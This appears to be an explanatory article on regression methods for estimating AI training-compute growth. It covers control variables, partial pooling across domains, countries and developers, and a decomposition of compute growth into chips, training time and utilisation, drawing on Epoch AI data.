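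A confounder is a common cause of the variable of interest and the outcome. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) show in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* that controlling for one removes the bias it creates. Nothing causes the calendar date, so the slope on time has no confounders in this strict sense. But time is often a confounder when the question is about another variable. Suppose two developers follow the same trend of 0.5 OOM per year, but one releases its systems two years later on average. A comparison without release date shows a gap of 1 OOM, and adding release date correctly reduces it to zero.

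Sometimes the right factor is missing and only a stand-in is available. Suppose the invented dataset recorded each project's budget but not the type of organisation. Industrial budgets are 2 OOM larger than academic ones, and all budgets grow by 0.2 OOM per year. Adding log budget to the regression gives a slope of 0.3 OOM per year, which is too low because budget also absorbs some of the growth within each type. Leaving it out gives 0.7, which is too high. Angrist and Pischke (2009), in *Making Regression Make Sense*, analyse this problem using the example of ability tests taken after people finish school. They conclude that the correct value lies between the two estimates if all the relationships involved are positive, as they are here.

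### Mediators

A mediator is a variable through which growth happens. Cluster size is one, because developers increased training compute partly by using more chips. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that compute grows by 0.7 OOM per year, of which 0.3 comes from larger clusters and 0.4 from everything else. Adding the logarithm of cluster size to the regression lowers the slope on time to 0.4, or 2.5x per year. Reporting 2.5x as the growth of compute "after controlling for cluster size" would be wrong if readers would take it as a better estimate of overall growth, which is still 5.0x per year.

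In the extreme case, an analyst adds the logarithms of chip count, peak speed, training time and utilisation. Together these determine compute, so the slope on calendar time is zero. Cinelli and colleagues call this overcontrol bias.

A mediator belongs in the regression when the question is how much compute grew through other factors. Even then, the estimate can be wrong if something unmeasured affects both the mediator and compute. For example, ambitious projects may get more chips and also train for longer. A system with ten times as many chips would then use more than ten times the compute, and the coefficient on log cluster size might be 1.3 instead of 1. The slope on time would be 0.7 − 1.3 × 0.3 = 0.31, or 2.0x per year, even though the factors other than cluster size grew 2.5x per year. Measuring the growth of each component directly avoids this error.

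Larger budgets are one of the main ways companies have scaled up training, even though spending can look like a background characteristic of a developer. When a regression includes each run's cost, its slope over time mostly measures how much more compute a dollar bought each year.

### Variables that compute affects

The most misleading factors to add are consequences of compute, such as citations or benchmark scores. Adding citations, for example, means comparing models that have equally many citations but different release dates. If compute attracts citations, the earlier model probably used an unusually large amount of compute for its time, while the later one may be ordinary, so the difference between them understates the growth in compute.

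Cinelli and colleagues give a formula for the size of this bias. In Epoch AI's regression on 428 notable models, release date accounts for 60% of the variation in log compute. If some measure of fame depended only on compute and chance, and had a correlation of 0.8 with log compute, adding it would multiply the slope by

(1 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.60 × 0.64) = 0.58

Estimated growth would fall from 4.7x to 2.5x per year, though nothing about the systems had changed.

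Adding benchmark scores as a factor can even reverse the slope's sign, because scores depend on release date as well as compute. If better training methods were worth 0.5 OOM of compute each year and scores depended only on compute and training methods, compute would fall by 0.5 OOM per year among models with equal scores. That slope is a reasonable measure of progress in training methods, but not of how fast training runs grew.

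A variable affected by compute can bias the estimate, even if it is left out of the regression, when it determines which systems enter the dataset. Cinelli and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the nineteenth century, when the recorded height of British and American men fell even though childhood nutrition improved. One possible explanation is that many of the records cover only soldiers, and taller men may have enlisted less often because they had better civilian opportunities. Datasets of notable AI models can have the same problem when citations determine which models are included, and leaving citations out of the regression does not remove it.

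Angrist and Pischke's rule of thumb is that variables fixed before the variable of interest are generally good controls, and variables it could have affected are suspect. Cinelli and colleagues give exceptions to both parts of this rule and recommend drawing a diagram of what causes what. Timing is of limited help for a compute trend, because almost everything about an AI industry changes over time. It is more useful to ask whether the measured growth could have happened through the factor, or whether compute could have changed the factor.

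### The cost in precision

Even a suitable factor can make the slope less certain. If the residuals have variance σ² and are uncorrelated with one another, the variance of the estimated slope is

σ² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² × 1 / (1 − R²)

R² here comes from a regression of *release date* on the other factors, so it does not measure how well the model predicts compute. The last term is the variance inflation factor. It follows from the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, because the long regression estimates the slope using only the variation in release date that the other factors don't explain, which is a share 1 − R² of the total.

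The table applies this to the 428-model estimate of 4.7x per year, assuming the slope and the scatter around the line stay the same.

| R² of release date on the other factors | Variance of the slope | Standard error | 90% interval for growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 1 times | 4.3x to 5.2x |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.4 times | 4.1x to 5.4x |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 3.2 times | 3.5x to 6.3x |
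| 0.99 | 100 times | 10 times | 1.8x to 12x |

At an R² of 0.9, the 428 models estimate the slope about as precisely as 43 would without the added factors, and at 0.99, about as precisely as 4 would. Values this high are likely for factors that rise smoothly with time, such as the speed of the best available chip or the industry's total spending, but unlikely for characteristics such as country or domain, which vary widely among systems released in the same year.

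However, the scatter rarely stays the same. A factor that explains much of the variation in compute reduces σ², which can more than offset the inflation. In the academic-industrial example, R² is only 0.08, so the inflation is small. If systems of the same type and year have a scatter of 0.5 OOM, adding the factor cuts the standard error of the slope from about 0.11 to 0.05 OOM per year. Adding a factor generally makes the slope more precise if the factor is related to compute but not to date, and less precise if it is related to date but not to compute.

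Adding a factor can also use up many of a small sample's degrees of freedom. Suppose an analyst has 30 systems from 12 developers and gives each developer its own intercept. These fixed effects require 11 dummy variables, each equal to 1 for one developer's systems and 0 for all others. With the overall intercept and the slope on time, the regression has 13 coefficients, which leaves 17 degrees of freedom to estimate the scatter, compared with 28 without the dummies.

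The dummies use up degrees of freedom even if developers do not differ at all. By chance alone, 11 irrelevant dummies would account for an average of 11/29, or 38%, of the variation in compute, so a higher R² for the whole regression is weak evidence that developers differ. They would account for a similar share of the variation in release dates, which inflates the standard error of the slope by about 27%. A 95% interval becomes about 30% wider, because 17 degrees of freedom also require a slightly larger multiplier.

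A developer with only one system also stops contributing to the slope, because its dummy fits that system perfectly and leaves no variation in release date or compute to estimate the slope from. If 6 of the 12 developers appear only once, the growth rate comes entirely from the other 24 systems.

Analysts sometimes subtract each developer's averages and then run a simple regression on what is left. This gives the right slope, but ordinary software does not account for the subtracted averages, so it assumes 28 degrees of freedom instead of 17 and reports a standard error about 22% too small. Ding (2020) gives the exact correction in *The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* and credits Lovell with stressing the need for one in 1963.

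### Changed slopes and lost stars

A slope estimate is biased only relative to a stated target, so a change in the slope does not prove that the short regression was biased, though people often treat it as proof. As Angrist and Pischke emphasise, the omitted-variable formula is a mechanical link between two regressions, and it holds whether or not the long one is right. In the academic-industrial example, 0.7 overstates growth within each type by as much as 0.5 understates growth in the dataset as a whole.

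Adding a control can lower a coefficient for different reasons, as Angrist and Pischke's data on 2,434 American men show. Without controls, each extra year of schooling goes with an increase of 0.132 in log wages. Adding family background and basic demographic characteristics lowers this to 0.114, and adding a test of ability lowers it to 0.087. These controls plausibly remove the effect of advantages that better-educated men would have had anyway. Adding occupation lowers the coefficient to 0.066, but education helps people enter better-paid occupations, so this last drop may not be evidence that the earlier estimate was biased.

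Even if adding factors leaves the slope unchanged, the estimate may still depend on which factors are included, because their effects can cancel out. For example, a rising industrial share might add 0.2 OOM per year while a growing number of small specialised models subtracts 0.2. Adding both factors would leave the slope unchanged, but adding only one would change it. If nobody has measured a factor, researchers can still use the formula to calculate how strong it would have to be to change the slope by a given amount. Formal sensitivity analysis builds on the same idea.

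Regression tables often mark a coefficient with a star if it differs from zero at the 5% significance level. Suppose a regression on 30 systems gives a slope of 0.60 OOM per year with a standard error of 0.20. The slope is three standard errors from zero, so it is starred. The analyst then adds a factor that accounts for 90% of the variation in release dates. If the slope and the scatter stay the same, the standard error rises to 0.63. The slope is now less than one standard error from zero, so it is no longer starred.

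The estimated growth rate is still 4.0x per year, but its 95% interval now runs from −0.7 to 1.9 OOM per year, or from a fivefold annual decline to growth of about 80x. The interval is this wide because time and the factor moved too closely together to separate their effects, so the result does not show that compute stopped growing once the factor was held constant. A joint test of both coefficients may still find very strong evidence that at least one of them is nonzero.

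## Separate trends by domain, country and developer

Adding a group as a factor, as in the academic-industrial example, gives each group its own level of compute but the same growth rate. To find out whether compute is growing faster for language models, Chinese models or OpenAI's models than for others, an analyst has to let the growth rate differ between groups.

### Three ways to include a group

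The simplest method splits the data and fits a line to each group g alone:

log10(C) = a_g + b_g·t + error

Fitting a separate trend to each group assumes nothing about how the groups relate. Each group has its own intercept, slope and amount of scatter, so a group of 13 systems has only 13 data points for estimating all three.

A regression with group intercepts uses all the systems together and gives them one slope:

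log10(C) = a_g + b·t + error

The fitted lines are parallel, which assumes that the ratio between the groups' compute stays the same from year to year. If that is false, b is still a weighted average of the slopes from the separate fits:

b = Σ S_g·b_g / Σ S_g, where S_g = Σ (tᵢ − t̄_g)² within group g

Groups with longer histories get more weight in the shared slope. Epoch AI's 2024 data on top models cover nearly twelve years for Google DeepMind and less than seven for OpenAI. If both companies had released models at even intervals, each Google DeepMind model would have about three times the weight of an OpenAI model.

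The same method works for outcomes other than compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) relates the length of task a model can complete to its training compute, within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. It uses one shared slope and a separate constant for each model-benchmark group, so that differences between families are not mistaken for an effect of compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) includes developer and period effects. One variant has an intercept for every quarter, but some quarters contain too few models to estimate one.

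An interaction lets the slopes differ within a single regression. With two groups, G is 1 for systems in one group and 0 for the rest:

log10(C) = a + b·t + c·G + d·(G × t) + error

The slope is b in the second group and b + d in the first, so d is the difference in growth rates. This regression produces the same two lines as separate fits, but it also gives a standard error for d. The usual version assumes that both groups scatter equally around their lines, which understates the uncertainty in a small group's slope if its systems scatter more.

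The coefficient c is the gap between the groups at t = 0, which may be years before either group had any systems. Moving t = 0 from 2010 to 2020 changes c by ten times d, even though the fitted lines stay the same. Analysts who want to report a gap in level should set t = 0 at a date they care about.

Differences in level are usually easier to detect than differences in slope. Suppose two groups each have 25 systems spread evenly over four years, with a scatter of one order of magnitude. A fourfold difference in compute at the average date would be 2.1 times its standard error. A difference between growth rates of 5x and 2.5x per year would be only 1.3 times its standard error, even though it would compound to a factor of about a thousand over a decade.

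### Partial pooling

Separate fits ignore what the other groups show, while a shared slope ignores any real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise between them. It treats the groups' true slopes as draws from a common distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and moves each group's estimate towards the mean:

partially pooled slope = w·b_g + (1 − w)·μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s_g²)

Here s_g is the standard error of the group's own slope. If that slope is measured precisely, w is near 1 and the estimate hardly changes, while a noisy slope moves most of the way to μ. Every group gets the shared slope if τ is zero and keeps its own if τ is very large.

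The data help determine τ. If the group estimates differ by no more than their standard errors would produce by chance, the estimate of τ is zero. This estimate is rough with only three or four groups and close to useless with two. The method also assumes that the analyst has no prior reason to expect any particular group to have the fastest trend.

### Domain

Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate trend lines to four domains in 2022, because different domains use different architectures and might scale differently. The "other" group combined every domain with fewer than ten systems, including speech, driving, robotics and recommender systems. The table converts their doubling times to growth factors. The last column shows the results after partial pooling, a rough calculation that treats each interval as symmetrical in orders of magnitude.

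| Domain, 2009–2022 | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year | 95% interval | After partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 months | 4.0x | 3.1x to 5.1x | 4.1x |
| Language | 36 | 4.8 months | 5.7x | 3.8x to 7.6x | 4.9x |
| Games | 13 | 4.5 months | 6.3x | about 1x to 13x | 4.3x |
| Other | 19 | 6.8 months | 3.4x | 2.8x to 4.2x | 3.6x |

Games have the highest estimate and the least support for it. The interval runs from no growth to about 13x per year, and its lower end is so close to zero growth that the doubling-time interval includes negative values. Partial pooling therefore moves the games estimate more than 90% of the way to the mean of 4.2x. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that games had no consistent trend. They suggested that the data might be too sparse, that each game might be its own domain, or that nobody had advanced game-playing systems as steadily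 as other kinds. The games category also mixes very large corporate projects with much smaller ones.

The evidence that language grew faster than the rest is suggestive. The slope for language is about 1.6 standard errors above that for vision and 2.5 above that for "other", but the second comparison is the most extreme of six possible pairs. The difference in level is clearer, with the language line ending at 2e23 FLOP and the vision line about thirty times lower, at 6e21. If both lines end at about the same date, extending them backwards puts them within a factor of about two around 2013, so most of the gap opened during the period studied.

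By 2024, language also seemed to be far ahead in growth. Epoch AI found that compute for notable language models had grown 9.5x per year (90% interval 7.4x to 12.2x), against 4.1x for all notable models. The gap between these figures does not isolate the effect of domain, because the two trends cover different periods and the trend for all models includes the language models. The trend for all models starts in 2010. The language trend starts in June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Epoch AI chose the later start because its database had only 21 earlier language models with compute estimates. A regression with an interaction between domain and time would compare language models with other systems over the same years.

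At those rates, the compute of language models relative to notable models as a whole would grow 2.3x each year, or more than 4,000x over a decade. Epoch AI proposed that language models had only been catching up, growing quickly as the field became popular and slowing once they reached the frontier. As evidence, growth among the ten largest language models at any time slowed around mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3, and then continued at 5.0x per year (3.1x to 7.3x).

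The 5.0x estimate covers only the top ten language models and allows the trend line to bend, while the 9.5x estimate does neither. The bend accounts for the drop, because a single straight line fitted to the top ten models over the whole period gives 10.0x. For the full set of notable language models, a straight line fits better than a bent one, so the slowdown is well supported only among the largest models.

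Later data favour the catch-up explanation. Epoch AI's headline rate of 5x per year for frontier language models since 2020 now covers two and a half more years than the 2024 analysis, and growth has not returned to 9x or 10x. The 2024 rate of 5.0x is also compatible with the 4.2x per year (3.6x to 4.9x) found for frontier models of all kinds since about 2018, partly because the two samples have shared many systems since about 2020. Compute for the largest language models therefore grew faster than for the frontier as a whole before about 2020, but the data show no clear difference after that.

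### Country

In 2025, Epoch AI compared large language models developed in China with those developed elsewhere. It used its full database instead of the notable subset, because Chinese models had been less likely to qualify as notable. Staff selected the models in this order:

1. They took a snapshot of 2,361 models on 7 January 2025 and added compute estimates for 11 important models that lacked them, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
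2. They dropped models without a publication date or a compute estimate, which left 2,233.
3. They labelled 485 models as developed in China, meaning that at least one of the developers had its headquarters there, and 1,748 as developed elsewhere.
4. They removed AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero and models that someone had fine-tuned separately from an existing model, such as Med-PaLM.
5. Within each of the two groups, they kept models that were among the ten largest at release.
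6. They kept only language and multimodal models, and only those released since 2018.

This left 49 models from China and 60 from elsewhere. The count in the second step is puzzling, because the database had only 1,429 compute estimates by late November 2026. However, the later steps would have removed any model without a compute estimate.

Choosing the ten largest models of any kind before filtering by domain excluded most language models from 2018 and 2019, because they were smaller than the leading vision and game-playing systems. The sample therefore leaves out the years in which language models were catching up. Filtering by domain first would have included those models and probably made both trends steeper.

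The fitted lines gave growth of 2.9x per year for Chinese models since late 2021 and 4.8x per year for the others. These rates cover different periods, because the Chinese line changes slope in October 2021, while a single straight line covers the other models from 2018 onwards. Epoch AI inferred the 11 added estimates from benchmark scores and considered them more speculative than most of its data, but found no noticeable effect on the results.

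Epoch AI also repeated the comparison using only the largest model at any time in each group, which gave growth of 3.1x per year in China and 4.2x elsewhere since late 2021. It judged the trends "not highly sensitive to this choice", which is fair for each trend separately but less so for the difference between them. The gap between the two groups widens by a factor of 1.66 each year with the top ten models and 1.35 with only the largest, so the difference in growth rates, measured in orders of magnitude, is 40% smaller with only the largest. Choosing the shape of each trend by BIC alone reduces the difference further, with growth of 3.5x per year in China and 4.3x elsewhere.

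The top ten models are a larger share of the 485 Chinese models than of the 1,748 in the other group, so the Chinese sample is less selective. If releases became more frequent at different rates in the two groups, that alone would widen or narrow the gap between the slopes. Coverage of Chinese models may also be worse, although Epoch AI expected this to matter little at the frontier.

The difference in level is much more certain than the difference in slope. At 2.9x per year, the Chinese trend would have taken about two years to reach the other trend's level at the time, which implies a gap of about eightfold. The alternative fit, with 3.5x growth and a delay of 1.5 years, implies a gap of about 6.5-fold. Both gaps are far larger than how much the trends diverged in a year under any of the fits. The slopes probably differed too, but estimates of how fast the gap was widening range from about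 1.2x to 1.7x per year. Partial pooling cannot help estimate the difference in slope, because two groups contain almost no information about how much growth rates typically vary between countries.

A later update, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), reported that the gap in training compute had grown, "though not dramatically so", but it relied on a chart and gave no new slopes. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the three pairs of growth rates would have widened the gap by factors of about 1.3, 1.5 and 1.9, and the update's description is too vague to rule out either of the first two. The update also noted that the models with the most compute are not always the best ones, and included a guess that the gap in companies' overall compute budgets had not changed much. Some of those budgets were already far apart in 2025, when Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute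 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

### Developer

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis also fitted separate trends for three companies. It included each model that was at some point among its company's ten largest. Google DeepMind's trend includes models from Google Brain and Google Research, and Meta's includes those from its time as Facebook. Anthropic had released too few models to fit a trend.

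| Models | Growth per year | 90% interval | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, top models | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x | August 2017 to May 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, top models | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x | July 2012 to May 2024 |
| Meta AI, top models | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x | July 2015 to May 2024 |
| OpenAI, five flagship GPT models | 10.9x | 4.0x to 62.6x | not stated |

The article's text gives the intervals for Meta and for top language models since mid-2020 as 90% intervals, but its summary table labels them 80%. If the table is right, 90% intervals would be nearly 30% wider in orders of magnitude.

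The three estimates differ no more than chance would produce if all three companies had grown at the same rate, even though Meta's is the highest. A standard calculation from the published intervals therefore estimates τ as zero, and partial pooling would give every company the shared rate of 5.4x per year. With only three companies, an estimate of zero does not prove that they grew at the same rate. If the true slopes varied with a standard deviation of 0.1 OOM per year, partial pooling would put OpenAI at 5.6x, Google DeepMind at 5.1x and Meta at 6.3x. OpenAI's estimate would move about three quarters of the way to the mean because its own data constrain it so little, while Meta's would move about halfway.

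The trends also cover different periods. Google DeepMind's includes the years from 2012 to 2017, when the frontier was growing faster, and OpenAI's barely does. A company's slope over its own history therefore reflects both when it started and how fast it scaled. Fitting all three trends over the years they share would remove this problem but make the intervals even wider.

The growth estimate for the five flagship GPT models is very uncertain because the group is so small. The central estimate, 10.9x per year, is twice that for OpenAI's top models, but the upper end of its interval is about sixteen times the lower end. The high rate also comes mostly from the early models. Training compute grew only 4.5x per year between GPT-3 (about 3e23 FLOP, May 2020) and GPT-4 (about 2e25 FLOP, March 2023). Epoch AI considered the wider set of OpenAI models more representative, and noted that a slowing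 trend would fit the five flagships better than a straight line. If these five were the only OpenAI data, partial pooling with the same assumed spread would lower their estimate to about 6.2x, which would depend almost entirely on data from the other two companies.

So the training data do not clearly show different slopes for the three developers. We also can't tell from the growth rates which company trained larger models, since that depends on the intercepts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives more recent estimates of levels, but they cover all the computing capacity that five leading developers used at the end of 2025, for research and serving customers as well as training. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Google DeepMind 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million), so their order is uncertain.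 SpaceXAI used 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70 million), clearly less than either.

Even the capacity gap between OpenAI and SpaceXAI is only a factor of 2.8. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so the gap equals about nine months of growth at that rate. A gap this small can reverse quickly when one company opens a large data centre, so a fixed intercept for each developer is a doubtful assumption over long periods.

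Spending data allow a comparison that includes Anthropic. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), reports that OpenAI's compute spending is growing by 3x. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026. Anthropic may therefore be growing faster because it is catching up from a lower level, as language models did before 2020. The spending figures also do not show how much went into training runs.

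## Splitting compute growth into chips, cluster size and training time

Training compute is a product of measurable factors, so analysts can split its growth rate among them. Two developers can raise their training compute at the same rate, one by buying more chips and the other by running the same chips for longer.

### Why the slopes must add up

The hardware method of estimating compute also works as a definition:

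compute = speed per chip × number of chips × training time × utilisation

The two sides are always equal because utilisation is the ratio of achieved speed to peak speed. Rahman reports in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* that Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1-405B. Each has a peak speed of about 9.9e14 operations per second. Running them all at peak speed for 89 days would give 1.25e26 FLOP. Training used 3.8e25 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 30%.

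Taking logarithms turns the product of the four parts into a sum. A least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the outcomes, and the weights depend only on the release dates. If every regression uses the same models, the slopes of the four logged parts therefore add up exactly to the slope of log compute, even if none of the trends is straight. Equivalently, the growth factors of the four parts multiply to give the growth factor of compute.

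### The rates since 2018

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each part, using frontier models (those in the top 10 by compute when they were released) from 2018 onwards.

| Part | Growth per year | Interval | OOM per year | Share of growth | Share with utilisation included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 0.149 | 27% | 25% |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 0.228 | 41% | 38% |
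| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 0.185 | 33% | 31% |
| Utilisation | 1.1x | 1.0x to 1.2x | 0.041 | left out | 7% |

The intervals are 80% for the first three rows and 90% for utilisation.

The first three rates multiply to 3.65x per year, but the trend fitted directly to training compute is 4.17x. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, and another of its results supports this. For models with speed, number of chips and training time all on record, it multiplied the three values and fitted a trend to the product, which grew by 4.27x per year. This product also leaves out utilisation, so the difference between 4.27x and 3.65x must come from which models entered each fit. Rising utilisation could still account for some of the gap between 3.65x and 4.17x, since 3.65 × 1.1 = 4.0.

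### How missing values open a gap

Developers disclose some facts about a model and not others. Epoch AI's table of training times includes Grok 3 but not Grok 4, although Grok 4 has a compute estimate. A model like this affects the slope for compute but not the slope for training time.

For example, suppose a developer releases one model a year for five years. Each year, speed per chip rises by 0.1 OOM, the number of chips by 0.2 OOM and training time by 0.2 OOM. The last training run is an exception, lasting 0.5 OOM longer than the trend predicts. With complete data, that run raises the slope for training time to 0.3, and the three slopes add up to 0.6, the slope for compute (4.0x per year). If the developer doesn't disclose the last run's length, the slope for training time falls to 0.2 and the three slopes add up to only 0.5 (3.2x per year), while the slope for compute is still 0.6.

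The missing value also distorts the comparison between the parts. Training time accounts for half the growth with complete data but only 40% without the last value, while the share from the number of chips rises from a third to 40%. Multiplying the three values for each model avoids the mismatch in the total but does not correct shares that come from the separate fits.

Epoch AI also used the bootstrap to test whether the 4.27x trend differs from the 4.17x trend. The 90% interval for the difference, apparently measured in growth factors, runs from −0.4 to 0.7, so the difference is not significant. The test is not very demanding, though. If utilisation rose by 1.1x per year, the product of the other three parts would grow by about 3.8x when compute grows by 4.17x, and that difference of about −0.4 is at the edge of the interval. The two trends also agree partly because Epoch AI staff estimate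 some models' compute by multiplying the same three values by an assumed utilisation.

### Contribution shares

Each part's share of the growth is its slope in OOM divided by the sum of the slopes:

share of chips = log(1.69) / [log(1.41) + log(1.69) + log(1.53)] = 41%

The growth factors themselves cannot be used for this, because they multiply instead of adding.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes larger clusters as "likely" the most significant driver of compute growth, and that caution is justified. The slopes for chips and training time differ by less than one standard error if their errors are independent.

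Including utilisation lowers the other three shares by about two or three percentage points each and leaves their order unchanged. Epoch AI left utilisation out because its trend was small and only 22 models had figures. The 90% interval for its share runs from 0% to 12%. Leaving it out is reasonable for ranking the parts, but the formula makes the remaining shares add up to 100% even when a factor is missing. Dividing the three slopes by the directly estimated slope for compute would give 24%, 37% and 30%, with 9% left unexplained. Unlike the number of chips, utilisation also has an upper limit. A developer that starts at 40% and improves by 1.1x per year would reach 100% in under ten years.

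Epoch AI found no statistically significant differences between results using the top 5, 10 or 15 models at release, though the median share of compute growth attributed to the number of chips was 48% with the top 5 and 40% with the top 10.

The starting year matters more for speed per chip, which grew by 1.6x per year from 2017 and 1.4x from 2018. The higher rate is well outside the 80% interval for the 2018 start because that interval covers chance variation in the sample but not the choice of starting year. At the higher rate, if the other two slopes stayed the same, speed per chip would account for 33% of the growth, overtaking training time at 30%. A likely reason for the difference is a jump in the speed of Nvidia's chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) lists a peak speed of 19 trillion operations per second for the P100, released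 in 2016, and 125 trillion for the V100, which it dates to March 2018. The A100 followed in 2020 with 312 trillion, a much smaller proportional increase. A sample that starts in 2017 probably includes more models trained before the first jump.

The estimated growth in the number of chips also depends on how it is measured. Rahman compares 800 chips for a Google model in 2016 with 16,384 for a Meta model in 2024, a rise of about 1.5x per year. This comparison uses only two models, and Google trained Gemini Ultra on a larger cluster whose exact size it did not report.

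### Holding cluster size constant

The accounting leaves growth of 4.17 / 1.69 = 2.5x per year for everything except the number of chips. A regression that includes log cluster size as a factor seems to ask for the same number, but it often gives a different one. By the omitted-variable formula, its slope on time is

0.620 − g × 0.228

where g is the coefficient on log cluster size. The accounting sets g to 1, because ten times as many chips do ten times as much work if nothing else changes. The regression estimates g from models released at about the same time, and other things do change between them. If g is 0.7, the remaining growth is 2.9x per year, and if g is 1.3, it is 2.1x.

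A value below 1 is plausible where developers use long runs to make up for small clusters. The research collaboration BigScience trained BLOOM on only 384 chips and took 117 days to reach 3.7e23 FLOP. OpenAI reached 3.1e23 FLOP with GPT-3 in 15 days, so its cluster must have performed more than six times as many operations per day. A value above 1 is plausible if projects with large clusters also train for longer. Cluster size is a mediator in both cases.

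Neither method shows what caused the growth. A 41% share for the number of chips does not mean that growth would have been 41% slower if clusters had stayed the same size. Developers might have trained for longer, as BigScience did, or invested less because larger models were out of reach. The three factors also share causes, and Epoch AI links all three trends to a surge in investment, with AI development budgets growing by about 2–3x per year. Investment is not listed as a separate factor because it increases compute through the other three.

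### Training cost

The number of chips and the training time can also be used to estimate the cost of a run. Multiplying them gives chip-hours, and multiplying chip-hours by a price per chip-hour gives the cost. Cottier and colleagues base that price mainly on how much value the hardware loses during training. They assume that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones appear, so a 90-day run uses up about 8% of the value the hardware had when the run began. They then add the cost of energy.

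On this measure, the cost of training frontier models grew by 2.4x per year (90% interval 2.0x to 2.9x), based on 41 models from October 2015 to December 2023. Epoch AI's dashboard for November 2026 lists 3.5x per year, without the period, sample or method. Epoch AI's page on training costs still lists 2.4x.

The definition of cost probably explains little of the difference. Cottier and colleagues found growth of 2.5x per year both for cloud rental prices and for the cost of buying the hardware. The definition changes the estimated cost far more than its growth rate. Estimates based on cloud prices are on average about twice those that count only energy and the share of the hardware's value used up in training. For GPT-4, that narrower cost was an estimated $40 million, while the hardware cost an estimated $800 million to buy. The choice of definition affects the growth rate only if the ratio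 between definitions changes over time. The faster company-wide rates in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, 4x per year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI, cover more than training runs.

The choice of sample matters more. Leaving out models trained on Google's TPU chips raises the estimate from 2.4x to 3.0x, based on 22 models. Google does not sell these chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their cost. They put it at about $5,000 per chip for every generation, while the price of Nvidia's leading chip rose from $5,000 in 2014 to $15,000 in 2020.

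The paper's own revision had less effect, leaving the estimate at 2.4x. Cottier and colleagues originally used 45 models and reported a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. The revised interval is narrower mainly because it is a 90% interval.

The period appears to matter most. Epoch AI's current table lists estimated costs for 59 models, rounded to one significant figure. Straight lines fitted to those costs give these approximate rates:

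| Models in the fit | Number | Cost growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All, September 2016 to December 2023 | 51 | 2.4x |
| All, September 2016 to July 2025 | 59 | 2.7x |
| All, January 2020 to July 2025 | 38 | 4.6x |
| Language models in the table's top 5 at release, since January 2020 | 28 | 3.9x |

The first fit matches the published 2.4x. Adding the 2024 and 2025 models raises the estimate slightly, and starting in 2020 raises it much more. The dashboard's compute growth rate of 5x per year covers top-5 language models since 2020. If its cost figure covers a similar group, the later start more than explains the rise from 2.4x to 3.5x. The last fit is uncertain, with a 90% interval of about 3.1x to 4.9x, which includes 3.5x but not 2.4x.

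A few expensive early projects make the longer trends less steep. The table lists costs of $600,000 for AlphaGo Zero and $500,000 for AlphaGo Master, both from 2017. Leaving out these two raises the first fit from 2.4x to 2.7x. Their costs are also high for their revised compute figures. GPT-2 used about three times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero but has a listed cost of only $4,000. The AlphaGo costs probably still include the hardware used for self-play, which the compute figures appear to leave out.

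Grok 4, the largest recent entry, cost an estimated $500 million, which is between the two headline trends. Growth of 2.4x per year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 would give about $305 million by July 2025, when Grok 4 was released, and growth of 3.5x per year would give about $730 million.

Cost estimates can have the same mismatch as the compute decomposition. Cottier and colleagues note that dividing annual cost growth of 2.4x by annual growth in training time of 1.2x implies that hardware purchases grew by 2x per year, but they measured 2.5x. They attribute the difference to each analysis using different models. The 1.2x figure covers all notable models since 2010, and using the 1.53x figure for frontier models would widen the gap.

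### Training time

Estimates of growth in training time differ for similar reasons. *The length of time spent training notable models is growing* (Emberson, 2024) reports growth of 1.2x per year for notable models. Epoch AI found 1.4x per year (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x) for frontier language models since 2020, based on 38 models with known training times that were among the five largest at release. This is compatible with the decomposition's estimate of 1.53x, whose 80% interval starts at 1.37x. An accounting of power use in *Data on AI Models* puts the increase in training time at only 4x over ten years, or 1.15x per year.

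The 1.4x trend is also the basis for the forecast that runs will reach an economic limit around 2027. The limit exists because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose these are fixed when a run starts and improve by a factor of e^k each year. For a model due on a given date, a run of T years then produces an effective amount of training proportional to

T × e^(−kT)

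This is largest when T = 1/k. Epoch AI uses yearly improvements of 3x in algorithms and 1.35x in hardware performance per dollar, or 4.05x combined. k is then about 1.40, and the best training length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's published estimate.

Epoch AI estimated when training times will reach this limit by repeatedly drawing a growth rate and a limit from their bootstrap distributions and calculating the date for each pair. The median date was May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

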